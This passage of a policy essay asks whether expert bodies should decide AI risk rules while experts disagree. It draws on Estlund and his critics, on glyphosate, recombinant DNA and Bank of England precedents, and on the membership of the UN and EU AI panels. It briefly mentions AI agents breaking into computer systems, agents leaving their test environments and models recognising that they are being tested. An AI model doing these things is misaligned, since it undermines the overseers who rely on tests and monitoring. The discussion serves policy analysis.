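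The two sides have since moved closer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harms. In a July 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors acknowledged that industries had misused calls for evidence. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers, and suggested that governments treat expert disagreement as a reason to gather evidence faster. They also urged policymakers to help form a scientific consensus, although Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* acknowledges that "striking divides" among AI researchers will make this difficult.

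Some differences remain over rules that apply once a model's training has used a certain amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues defend these rules while admitting that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because the worst result of a registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and his co-authors warn against relying on such measures alone. More importantly, neither side has said how much evidence would justify blocking a model, and one appointment could still change that decision.

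## Does expertise give anyone the right to decide for others?

Suppose that a board of AI experts blocks a new model by one vote, and that the majority is right to think the model too dangerous. The company that built it could still ask why it has to obey. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that the board's knowing best isn't a good enough reason, though step 1 of the argument from disagreement relies on it. If he is right, expertise alone would not entitle a board to make rules even if all the experts agreed.

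### Estlund's argument

Plato thought that philosophers should rule because they understand justice better than other people do, and in the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund calls rule by those who know more "epistocracy". His argument against it has five steps.

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
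3. Nobody may rule over others without a justification that every "qualified" (roughly, reasonable) point of view could accept.
4. Whichever group claims to know best, some qualified points of view will doubt it.
5. So even if the group does know best, that doesn't give it the right to rule.

Estlund accepts both step 1 and step 2, though many defenders of democracy reject one or the other. Anyone who thinks that gender discrimination is unjust believes that political questions can have right answers, and everyone thinks that some people judge politics much worse than others. But Estlund rejects the jump from step 2 straight to the conclusion that the knowers should rule, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy.

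Voting would be a stupid way to make a life-and-death medical decision, but that doesn't show that expertise gives doctors the right to decide. A doctor may operate mainly because the patient has agreed to it. Most people have never agreed to be governed, so a government's authority needs some other source. In a debate on Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considered the suggestion that economists should have more votes because they know best. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked. He argued that the same case could be made for Catholics, who would have the right to rule everyone else if Catholicism was true and knowing best were enough.

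Step 3, the qualified acceptability requirement, depends heavily on which points of view are qualified. Estlund says in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) that a view can be mistaken and still be qualified, but that it isn't qualified just because someone holds it. A Nazi can't block a constitution, and neither can someone who rejects it because it doesn't make him king or because it gives too much power to the fairies. An atheist's doubt that the pope knows God's will is qualified, even if the pope does know it.

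Between these limits, Estlund offers examples but no general rule. When the philosopher David Enoch called this ad hoc, Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, admitted that he had no general account of what makes a view qualified. He also said he had given little positive argument for the requirement, beyond presenting it as an extension of religious toleration. He thinks people can judge particular cases without a general theory, as they do when they judge whether something is good. Judging case by case works for Nazis and atheists, but it gives less guidance on a new case such as a dispute among AI experts.

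Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes is the hardest test of step 4. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely, and that nobody could reasonably deny this. It doesn't follow that the extra votes would improve decisions, because educated people may differ from everyone else in other ways. If racists were more likely to go to university, for example, their prejudice could cancel out the benefit of their education. Philosophers call this the demographic objection. *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) notes that in surveys of basic political knowledge, white people, men and the rich tend to score higher than black people, women and the poor. Giving more votes to people with such knowledge would therefore give more power to groups that are already advantaged.

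Estlund argues that even if a government tried to correct for race, sex and income, people could still reasonably worry about biases that "we are not in a position to know or check for". He asks readers to imagine a literacy test for voters, like those once used in the American South, that had no detectable effect on the balance of race, class or religion among voters. He thinks people could still reasonably object to it, though he concedes that he has no further argument for this. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, add that choosing voters for their observed competence will often produce a biased group. A test of knowledge about AI safety would have the same flaw because it would favour the concerned camp.

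Knowledge still matters. If fairness were all that mattered, Estlund points out, a government could decide everything by tossing a coin. He models democracy on the jury trial. A jailer must not release a convict he believes is innocent, because jury trials tend to reach the right verdict and all reasonable people can see that they do. In the same way, he thinks a democratic law can bind people even when it is a mistake. Democracy has to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure available. Equal voting has an advantage here because it singles nobody out, so no citizen can ask why others were chosen instead.

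### Brennan and Lippert-Rasmussen on unequal power

Jason Brennan agrees that superior knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to rule. In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he says a nutritionist may not force a healthy diet on anyone, and nobody may make you listen to a Celine Dion album even if they can prove you would love it. But he thinks being ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics is a good reason to deny someone power over others. A government could deny such people power without claiming that experts have a right to rule.

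If some people lose the vote, everyone else rules over them, and they can still question who wrote the test that excluded them. According to Landa and Pevnick in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Brennan accepts that restricting the vote is unjust but considers it the lesser injustice. He compares universal suffrage to enforcing every jury verdict, even when the jurors were plainly incompetent.

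In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) observes that adults may overrule young children because the gap in competence is so large, and asks whether a large enough gap could also justify unequal political power. He doesn't conclude that it could, but he thinks defenders of democracy need an answer.

Brennan's principle would support keeping people who don't understand neural networks off a technical panel. But it doesn't help choose between the concerned and sceptical camps, because both have members who understand the technology very well. Hinton and LeCun, for example, don't differ in understanding the way an adult and a child do.

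Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues against the claim that the acceptability requirement rules out unequal votes. He points out that unnoticed traits can improve a group's judgement as well as damage it. If educated people turned out to be less prejudiced than average, the demographic argument would support giving them more votes. He also argues that an objection shouldn't count if it applies equally to every alternative. A country must have either equal or unequal voting, and the majority might have undetectable biases just as an educated minority might. The possibility of hidden bias therefore can't show that equal voting is better.

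Estlund had already answered a similar objection from another critic by arguing that only unequal voting singles people out and therefore needs the extra justification. He added that majorities have often come to support minorities they once oppressed. The first reply shows who has to make the case, but it doesn't show that the majority is less biased. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore seems right that a merely possible bias is weak evidence against a particular group. The worry about AI experts is less speculative, because people can point to known sources of bias, such as the way many safety researchers came to the field.

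Lippert-Rasmussen's rule about objections is also useful for AI, because it stops people from applying the argument from disagreement selectively. A citizen who rejects a board of concerned experts because leading sceptics disagree with it also has to reject a board of sceptics, because leading concerned experts disagree with that board.

Lippert-Rasmussen offers his own reason not to hand power to experts, even if everyone agreed who they were. People may work harder to carry out a decision they helped make, so the public's second-best decision could turn out better than an ideal one imposed by experts. An AI regulator would have to take this seriously, because it would rely on companies to report their own failures.

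### Viehoff: what does anyone gain by obeying?

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) reaches a conclusion like Estlund's without deciding which points of view are qualified. He imagines a plane passenger having a heart attack. A doctor on board can't perform the treatment but can tell another passenger how to do it. That passenger ought to follow the doctor's orders because doing so is the best way to save a life. The doctor's authority makes up for something the passenger lacks.

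This works only if the passenger is better at recognising a doctor than at treating a heart attack. Suppose a citizen answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. Two rival advisers always give opposite answers, and the better one is right 80% of the time. If the citizen picks an adviser by tossing a coin, the chance of a correct answer falls to 50%. Obeying an adviser is better than answering alone only if the citizen picks the better adviser more than two times in three.

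Viehoff adds that political authority has to cover nearly everyone, so most people would have to recognise the same expert. He doubts they could, because laws settle moral questions as well as technical ones. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, but people can only check someone else's record on moral questions by comparing it with their own considered views. People whose views differ will therefore pick different experts.

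He is more hopeful about scientific expertise, although he warns that determined people can destroy the public's ability to recognise it, and suggests that climate change denial may depend on this. The public can recognise some AI expertise, since citizens can check whether someone correctly predicted what AI models would be able to do. But none of Goldman's tests for choosing between experts shows which camp is right about catastrophe, so on that question a citizen has little reason to expect better results from obeying one camp rather than the other.

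### Two defences of limited expert rule

Landa and Pevnick think that elected government is already a defensible kind of epistocracy. A politician's vote is much more likely to decide an issue than an ordinary citizen's vote in a referendum, so politicians have more reason to study the issue. Elections give them a reason to use their power for the public's benefit. Voters can also choose able candidates and replace those who turn out to be biased, even if nobody could have identified the bias beforehand.

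In their view, the usual objections to epistocracy apply mainly to rulers whom citizens can't replace. But rotation alone doesn't remove the objections, which would still apply if a country held an intelligence test every four years and let only the top tenth vote.

Elections can remove bad officials only if voters can judge results. Landa and Pevnick argue that judging results is much easier than judging policies. People can tell whether there has been a terrorist attack without knowing how to prevent one. But voters can learn much less from results when the risk is an AI catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, the regulator may have been careful, lucky or far too strict, and voters couldn't tell which from the result. They could learn more from smaller incidents if companies had to disclose them.

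One popular compromise is to let citizens choose society's goals and leave experts to find the means. Landa and Pevnick see two problems with it. First, if officials say they have done as much as anyone could, citizens need expertise to know whether that is true. Second, people disagree about what is merely a means. A legislature told to minimise the loss of innocent life might ban both handguns and abortion, and many citizens would say it had violated rights that matter in themselves. Similarly, an agency told to minimise the risk of AI catastrophe might ban open models, although Narayanan and Kapoor consider the resulting concentration of power a danger in itself.

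Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, would give experts more independence by letting specialised institutions issue binding orders within their own field without the approval of elected officials. For example, citing the slow official response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans, Jeffrey suggests merging the US weather service with the federal disaster agency, so that forecasting an emergency would automatically activate the agency's powers.

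Jeffrey's proposal avoids disputes about who is wise by relying on fields such as medicine and climate science, where the public mostly accepts the profession's own standards for who counts as an expert. AI risk has no such standards. Jeffrey also grants that when scientists disagree, an outsider can have good reason not to believe a particular one. An automatic trigger for AI would therefore need a measurement that both camps accept. A capability test result might qualify, but an estimate of the chance of catastrophe would not.

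Jeffrey would require every order to offer options that people who don't share the experts' values could accept without giving up their basic commitments. For example, an AI agency could let a developer choose between continuous outside monitoring and keeping a model off the internet. It could hardly let developers who think catastrophe is impossible do nothing, because other people would suffer if those developers were wrong. Jeffrey recognises this limit, since citizens who choose badly can harm each other, unlike a boy who ignores his bedtime and mostly harms himself.

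### Does expert disagreement make a citizen's doubt reasonable?

Estlund's argument is about who should have political power in general. A critic has to add two steps that Estlund does not make to use it against an expert body on AI.

6. A citizen's doubt about the appointed camp is qualified, because other leading experts share it.
7. An expert body on AI holds the kind of power that step 3 restricts.

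Step 6 is a natural extension. Estlund requires only that a doubt not be crazy or vicious, not that any expert support it, and believing LeCun rather than Hinton is neither crazy nor vicious. But credentials alone can't make a doubt qualified. If one dissenting scientist were enough, a tobacco company could have defeated the case for smoking rules by hiring one. Jeffrey treats the belief that climate science is bogus as unqualified, even though a few people with scientific degrees hold it.

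A better test is whether the disagreement persists among people who know the evidence and have answered the other side's arguments. The dispute over AI catastrophe passes, because the two groups in the 2023 project understood most of each other's case and still disagreed.

However, this disagreement among experts makes only some doubts reasonable. A citizen can reasonably doubt that the risk is 20%, or that it is 0.12%. But neither camp denies that AI agents have broken into real computer systems, so a citizen who denies it can't cite expert disagreement as a reason. A board that orders companies to report such incidents doesn't need anyone to accept its estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

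In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs, and that policymakers who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. The demand for an explanation is reasonable, since citizens cannot assess a forecast if all they are given is a number.

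The rest of the principle is stricter than Estlund's conclusion. He thinks a law can bind people who reasonably consider it mistaken, as long as it comes from a procedure they have reason to accept. On his view, a legislature could debate a disputed estimate and then vote to restrict AI without first proving the estimate to everyone, because the law's authority would come from the vote.

A ban on acting on controversial beliefs also works badly when one person's freedom may endanger others. Estlund assumes that people have a stronger claim to be left alone in choices that affect only themselves than in choices that put others at risk. The concerned camp believes that training a very powerful model puts everyone at risk, while the sceptics believe it mostly doesn't. How strong a claim companies have to be left alone therefore depends on which camp is right.

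### Power that a legislature lends

Step 7 is false for most national agencies. Estlund objects to giving some citizens more votes than others, or all the votes, because they know more. Members of an agency get no extra votes. If a company asks why it has to obey them, the government can reply that an elected legislature gave them the job and can take it away. This reply doesn't require anyone to believe the members are wiser than other people.

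Viehoff separates the question of why people should obey whoever holds an office from the question of who should hold it. If a democratic law gives the office its authority, it makes sense to appoint an expert, and the public benefits from the expert's better judgement even if most people can't recognise it. In Viehoff's example of a government's chief scientist, a democratic decision obliges citizens to limit the spread of a disease, and following the scientist's instructions may be the best way to do so. The obligation comes from the democratic decision, and the scientist only shows citizens how to meet it.

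Jeffrey distinguishes lent authority from original authority to show what genuine expert rule would require. The European Chemicals Agency decides which products containing ammonium nitrate farmers may use, but its authority is lent because it received that power from elected members of the European Parliament through the European Commission. An institution with original authority would bind people even if no elected official had approved its orders. By this standard, an AI agency created by statute has only lent authority.

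A legislature could therefore fill an agency with members of one camp without violating Estlund's requirement. This may well be unwise, but citizens who dislike it can elect a different legislature. Viehoff advises anyone making such choices to allow for their own mistakes in judging who is reliable, especially when the choice will last for decades. The skills an office needs change as its problems change, so a law that permanently reserved seats for specialists in today's AI models would be riskier than appointing the same specialists for four years.

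The reply to the company also has to be true in practice. If politicians can override an agency only under strict conditions, as with some central banks, citizens have less control over the power they have lent. A legislature may also have the legal right to overrule an agency but not know when to use it. This could easily happen with AI if only the agency and the companies saw the test results behind a decision to block a model.

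Lippert-Rasmussen notes that Estlund's ban on ranking citizens by their wisdom covers only wisdom about what ought to be done, not knowledge of facts. A citizen can therefore accept that engineers are better at predicting what a model can do, but deny that they know better how much risk society should take. An agency told to prevent "unacceptable" risk would have to decide both how much risk is acceptable and whether a model exceeds that level. To stay within Estlund's limits, the legislature would have to set the level, perhaps after consulting a citizen jury, and leave the agency to judge whether a model exceeds it.

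### Bodies that no electorate can recall

Estlund's argument doesn't apply to the UN Panel for now, even though nobody can vote the panel out of office. His requirement restricts the power to command and coerce people, and the panel only advises governments.

A future international body might be able to set binding limits on the training of AI models. Jeffrey suggests that the World Trade Organization (WTO) already has original authority, because its ruling on the European Union's ban on seal products seemed to bind people because of the organization's expertise, not because it expressed anyone's will. The example is doubtful because governments joined the WTO by treaty and agreed to its system for settling disputes. An AI body would probably get its powers similarly, so its authority would also be lent.

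But governments would lend the body its authority, and some of them were never elected by the people the rules would bind. Voters in a single democracy could elect a government that promised to leave the treaty, but they could not replace the body's members, and leaving would not change the rules for any other country. Landa and Pevnick rely on repeated elections to remove biased officials, and the body would have no such elections. Hidden bias is therefore a greater worry for such a body than for a national agency. This again extends Estlund's argument, which concerns citizens who share a government.

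Lippert-Rasmussen's rule limits how far the objection goes. Without binding international rules, people in most countries would live with risks chosen by a few foreign companies and governments, which they can't vote out either. They could ask a frontier lab "why them and not me?" with at least as much justification. The lack of an electorate is a poor argument against international rules, but a good one for keeping more of the power with national legislatures. A treaty could require each legislature to approve new limits before they applied in its country, and could make the body's powers expire unless governments renewed them. It could also borrow Jeffrey's idea of options, with the body setting the level of safety countries had to reach and each legislature choosing between licences, audits and live monitoring to reach it.

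## How have other fields delegated decisions while their experts disagreed?

Governments often delegate decisions to experts who disagree with each other. The best argument for doing the same with AI is that regulators seldom have settled knowledge to wait for. A pesticide's approval expires on a fixed date, and someone has to decide whether to renew it even if toxicologists still disagree. A legislature that makes the decision itself faces the same disagreement, because it has to consult the same toxicologists, and it has less time to question them. It is also slower to change course when new studies appear. If this is right, step 2 of the argument from disagreement requires more agreement than most regulators have ever had.

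But the fact that governments delegate this way doesn't show that it works, or that it would for AI. Whether it would work for AI depends on what made it workable elsewhere.

### Glyphosate: two verdicts on one weedkiller

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, concluded that it probably causes cancer in humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on pesticides, concluded that it probably doesn't. IARC's verdict came from a panel of 17 scientists, while EFSA's came from its own staff and experts nominated by national governments. According to EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2015), all but one of the national experts agreed that neither human nor animal studies showed that glyphosate causes cancer.

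The usual explanation is that the two bodies answered different questions. IARC looks for hazards, whereas EFSA assesses risks. *EU hazard classification of glyphosate* (Ryan and Rasenberg, 2023) defines hazard as a substance's intrinsic harmful properties and risk as hazard combined with exposure. A chemical might therefore cause cancer at high doses and still be safe in the amounts people eat.

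The difference between hazard and risk does not fully explain the disagreement over glyphosate, because experts also disagreed about the hazard itself. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assesses only hazards, and ECHA (2022) reported that its risk committee saw no grounds for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

IARC and EFSA reached different conclusions about glyphosate partly because they assessed slightly different things. IARC considered glyphosate together with the commercial weedkillers that contain it, while EFSA considered the pure chemical and left the products to national authorities. Some of the products seem to damage DNA, which EFSA attributed to their other ingredients.

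The two bodies also considered different studies, because IARC uses only publicly available evidence. The European reviewers had unpublished company studies as well, including five valid animal studies that IARC had not seen. Members of IARC's panel objected that outsiders could not check the unpublished studies, and that nearly all the references in the report behind EFSA's conclusion were blacked out.

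Finally, IARC and the European reviewers interpreted some of the same animal studies differently. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice increasing doses of a chemical, starting from zero, and find tumours in 0, 1, 2 and 4 mice respectively. The upward trend is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but no single group differs significantly from the untreated mice. IARC counted trends like this as evidence that the chemical causes cancer. The European reviewers gave them less weight if no single group stood out or if other studies didn't show the same effect. Trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours, but anyone who checks many studies for many kinds of tumour will find some trends by chance.

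Choosing the body therefore meant choosing its rules of evidence. EU law normally bars pesticides whose active ingredient is a known or presumed human carcinogen, so the EU would probably have had to ban glyphosate if ECHA had followed IARC's rules. This gives some support to step 4 of the argument from disagreement, although the choice of body does not always favour the same side. Of the 53 pesticides that both systems had assessed by 2017, 29 received equivalent classifications, and the EU was stricter than IARC on 14.

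A legislature that sets up an AI agency faces similar choices. The agency may find a model dangerous if it examines only the model, but approve it if it examines the finished product, including monitors and limits on access. A panel that reads only published research may disagree with a regulator that can demand a company's internal tests. The legislature can specify in the statute what the agency examines and what evidence it can demand, before anyone knows which model the rules will affect. This leaves less for the appointees to decide.

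The EU kept making decisions about glyphosate without a consensus. In 2017 the European Commission cut its proposed renewal from ten years to five to win enough votes, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* (2023). When the approval next came up, in 2023, national governments voted twice without reaching the required majority for or against. Germany, France and Italy abstained in the second vote, according to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023). The decision then fell to the Commission, which renewed the approval for ten years, less than the maximum, and banned spraying to dry out crops before harvest, according to DW's *EU extends approval of the weedkiller glyphosate by 10 years*.

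The Commission can also reopen the question early. In June 2025 it asked both agencies to examine a new study in which rats developed tumours at doses the EU considers safe. ECHA's committee decided in September 2026 that the study did not change its conclusion (Henderson, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*). *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) reports that in November researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published three analyses that link glyphosate to cancer, contradicting the US Environmental Protection Agency. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) replied that the analyses contain no new data. The experts are still divided more than a decade after the two verdicts.

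Delegation has been workable here mainly because each approval expires and new evidence keeps arriving. If the EU is wrong, a later ban would stop further exposure, though too late for people who already had cancer. An AI law could easily copy the expiry date, but it helps only when there is time to correct a mistake. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a large enough catastrophe would prevent any later review.

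### Recombinant DNA: strict rules, later relaxed

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that this "recombinant" DNA could turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. As *Trust in Science* explains, one type could spread antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

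In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety precautions, which would be stricter for experiments they thought riskier. *Asilomar Goes Underground* notes that some scientists who weren't at the meeting disagreed with its aim, and that an argument among biologists in the Boston area led the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to consider its own rules.

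An NIH advisory committee turned the Asilomar agreement into detailed guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

Within six months the guidelines needed revision. Donald Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH at the time, gives two reasons for the trouble in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. First, the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts better understood how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the weakened bacterium used in most of the work, was to start an epidemic. So the committee's make-up did affect the rules, but because it lacked a relevant discipline, not because it left out one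 side of the debate. Second, the guidelines had no procedure for revision. They stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years, while opponents of the research sued the NIH and members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate it.

The revised guidelines of December 1978 added a procedure for future changes. The government appointed 14 new members to the committee, including six who were not biologists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and other scientists protested, fearing that laypeople would not understand the science. Yet the broader committee relaxed the rules. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the precautions for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80% of all studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the strain. Some scientists then wanted to make the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version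 that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe by 1982. In one reassuring experiment, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Opponents had gone to court to stop the experiment but lost in March 1978. Fredrickson wrote in his later memoir that the early restrictions had made it harder to find out how large the risks were.

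The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, estimates in the memoir's foreword that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. As a former member, he may be inclined to judge the committee kindly, but even a somewhat longer delay would have been a small loss if the danger had been real. The rules erred towards caution, and that error could be corrected later.

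A legislature could also start with strict AI rules and relax them later. Sceptics would object that delay also does a lot of harm, especially if other countries don't wait. Other industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their recombinant DNA policies at about the same time as the United States. Walters points out that the government paid for most of the recombinant DNA research, so scientists who broke the NIH's rules risked losing their grants. An AI regulator would lack this advantage because private investors pay for most frontier AI models, so AI rules would need the force of law.

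The larger difference is in how well past results predict future safety. Biologists were using the same K-12 strain of bacteria in 1981 as in 1974, so each safe experiment was evidence about the next one. AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a good record for one model is weaker evidence about its successor. Some AI models can also now recognise that they are being tested, which bacteria can't do. A long run of AI tests without serious harm would therefore justify relaxing the rules less than the biologists' record did.

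### The Bank of England: open dissent within a fixed aim

Economists often disagree about interest rates, and the British government designed the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee to set them anyway. Gordon Brown, then finance minister, gave the Bank control of interest rates in May 1997, and Parliament put the arrangement into law the following year. Five of the committee's nine members are Bank officials. The finance minister appoints the other four from outside the Bank for three-year terms, so that the Bank's own view is challenged. Each member has one vote, and the governor has a second vote to break a tie.

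The government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the committee chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write the finance minister an open letter explaining why and saying what the committee is doing about it.

The Bank of England publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted, so anyone can check a member's track record. In June 2007 the committee outvoted its governor, Mervyn King, by five to four when he wanted a higher rate, and it raised the rate a month later. Through the first nine months of 2008 David Blanchflower, an outside member, kept voting for lower rates than the majority chose, because he expected a recession. His colleagues agreed to only two small cuts, in February and April. In October, as the financial crisis worsened, the committee began a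 series of deep cuts.

In August 2025, four members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee wanted to keep the interest rate at 4.25%, four wanted to cut it by a quarter of a point, and one wanted to cut it by half a point. Since no option had a majority, the committee voted again, and the member who had wanted the larger cut settled for the smaller one. Compromise is easier when the options form a scale like this. A choice between approving and blocking an AI model has no obvious middle, but a legislature could create one by letting the regulator approve a model for a limited group of users, or only with live monitoring.

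The committee has made large mistakes. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and critics said that the committee had raised rates too late. But inflation figures come out every month, so everyone could see the problem. The committee stayed in place and corrected its policy, raising the rate from 0.1% to 5.25% between December 2021 and August 2023. Inflation was back at 2% by May 2024, though people had paid much higher prices in the meantime.

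An AI regulator could easily adopt named votes, published reasons and outside members. The public could then see which members had been right about questions that are later settled, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch misbehaviour. But the regulator would still lack the measurable target, and the frequent data on how far it has been missed, that the Bank's committee also relies on. A legislature could set targets for countable things, such as how quickly companies report incidents or how often agents leave their test environments. Experts would still disagree about how much progress on those targets reduces the chance of catastrophe. A poorly chosen target could even do harm by encouraging companies to test less, because a company that runs fewer tests will usually find fewer escapes.

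### Post-normal science

In the early 1990s, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed a framework called "post-normal science" for situations where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The name refers partly to Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles with methods they all accept, and partly to the normal way of making policy, in which experts establish the facts and politicians act on them.

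One problem that led to the framework is the "zero-infinity" risk, a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability by the damage. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, while a one-in-a-thousand chance gives eight million. If there are no past cases to show which probability is closer to correct, a government can't use this calculation to decide how much to spend on prevention.

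Funtowicz and Ravetz propose judging scientific advice by its quality rather than its certainty. Good advice makes its uncertainties and value judgements plain. They also want an "extended peer community" to review it, in which people affected by a decision examine the evidence alongside specialists. This approach fits well with the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act on a plausible danger before they have proof and puts more of the burden on developers to show that a technology is safe.

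The legal scholar Claudia Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), argues that AI meets all four of the framework's conditions. She criticises the EU's AI Act for recognising that AI is unpredictable while treating it much like an ordinary product that inspectors can certify before sale. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and leaves many details to technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, lead work on these standards, and companies that follow the official ones are presumed to comply with the Act. Charities, trade unions and small firms may take part, but large companies can afford many more specialists. Amodio warns that the industry's priorities could therefore appear in the standards as neutral technical facts.

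Amodio prefers two methods from UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency. One helps countries assess how ready they are for AI, and its steering committees include officials, companies, academics and civil society. UNESCO has tried it in a first group of 50 countries. The other is an ethical impact assessment that consults people whom an AI system might affect. As she describes them, these methods cover whether to use a system at all as well as how to make it acceptably safe. She wants a similarly broad range of participants to write the EU's standards.

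Her argument is strongest where the standards involve values, such as how much discrimination to tolerate from a hiring system. It is harder to apply to catastrophe, because the camps disagree about whether the fourth condition, urgency, holds. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration didn't expect AI to displace humans for centuries, and on that view most decisions about catastrophe are not yet urgent. A government that treats AI catastrophe as a post-normal problem therefore already leans towards the concerned camp.

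Amodio also shows that UNESCO's procedures match the framework, but not that they lead to better decisions. The recombinant DNA committee offers some evidence on that point. Berg's fear about laypeople proved exaggerated, since the enlarged committee understood the issues well enough to keep relaxing the rules. Walters thinks the new members also helped the public see the committee as representative. But the committee still needed biologists to measure the risk and a vote to settle its disagreements. An extended peer community for AI would need a voting rule too, and someone would have to decide who belongs to the community.

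## Who gets appointed to AI expert bodies, and is one camp favoured?

Politicians and international officials have already chosen the members of several AI bodies. Step 4 of the argument from disagreement is most worrying if those who choose members favour one camp, and the membership lists offer a partial check on whether they do.

### The UN Panel

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the forty seats on the UN Panel. According to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then recommended forty names, and the General Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

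The objections had little to do with the two camps. In the UN's summary of the debate, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, nobody asks whether the panel's forty members worry too much or too little about catastrophe. The US representative objected that the panel went far beyond what the UN was set up to do. Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel* that the representative also denied that the UN should dictate how countries govern AI. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Governments that discussed balance mostly meant balance between regions, disciplines and levels of development.

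The one-line biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show where the forty work:

| Main post | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University or academic institute | 27 | Yoshua Bengio; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online |
| Company | 7 | Senior researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce |
| Public research body | 3 | A research director at Australia's national science agency |
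| Charity or news organisation | 2 | Maria Ressa, co-founder of the news site Rappler |
| Not clear from the biography | 1 | Haitao Song of China |

The categories overlap a little. Two of the seven company members are also professors, and three of the academics have helped to found firms.

Few of the forty panellists specialise in AI catastrophe. Bengio is one of the best-known members of the concerned camp, but only two of the other biographies mention AI safety or alignment. About ten mention ethics, responsible AI, rights or effects on society, and many of the rest describe work on subjects such as health care, language or data visualisation. A biography doesn't reveal what someone believes, so an expert on data visualisation may still think extinction quite likely. But the panel's makeup suggests that the selectors weren't trying to fill it with specialists in AI catastrophe.

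The choice of chairs favours the concerned camp more clearly. Bengio leads the panel with Ressa, who said when its first report appeared that the risks to "our species" were too high. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report and belongs to the EU's Scientific Panel. In October 2024 he became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

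His reputation is enough to explain this, since he has won the Turing Award and is the most cited computer scientist in the world. He is also only one of forty people on one panel and one of sixty on another. Still, a chair can influence which topics a report covers and in what order. Because of the overlap, a minister who finds the same warning in the UN Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report should not count it as two independent findings.

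### The EU's Scientific Panel

Members of the concerned camp are much easier to find on the EU's panel of sixty. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who each co-founded an AI safety organisation, and Mantas Mazeika, who has worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction. It also includes Jakub Growiec, co-author of *The Economics of p(doom)*. Some members, such as the philosopher Judith Simon and the legal scholar Michèle Finck, come from other fields. But neither this panel nor the UN's includes LeCun, Narayanan or Kapoor.

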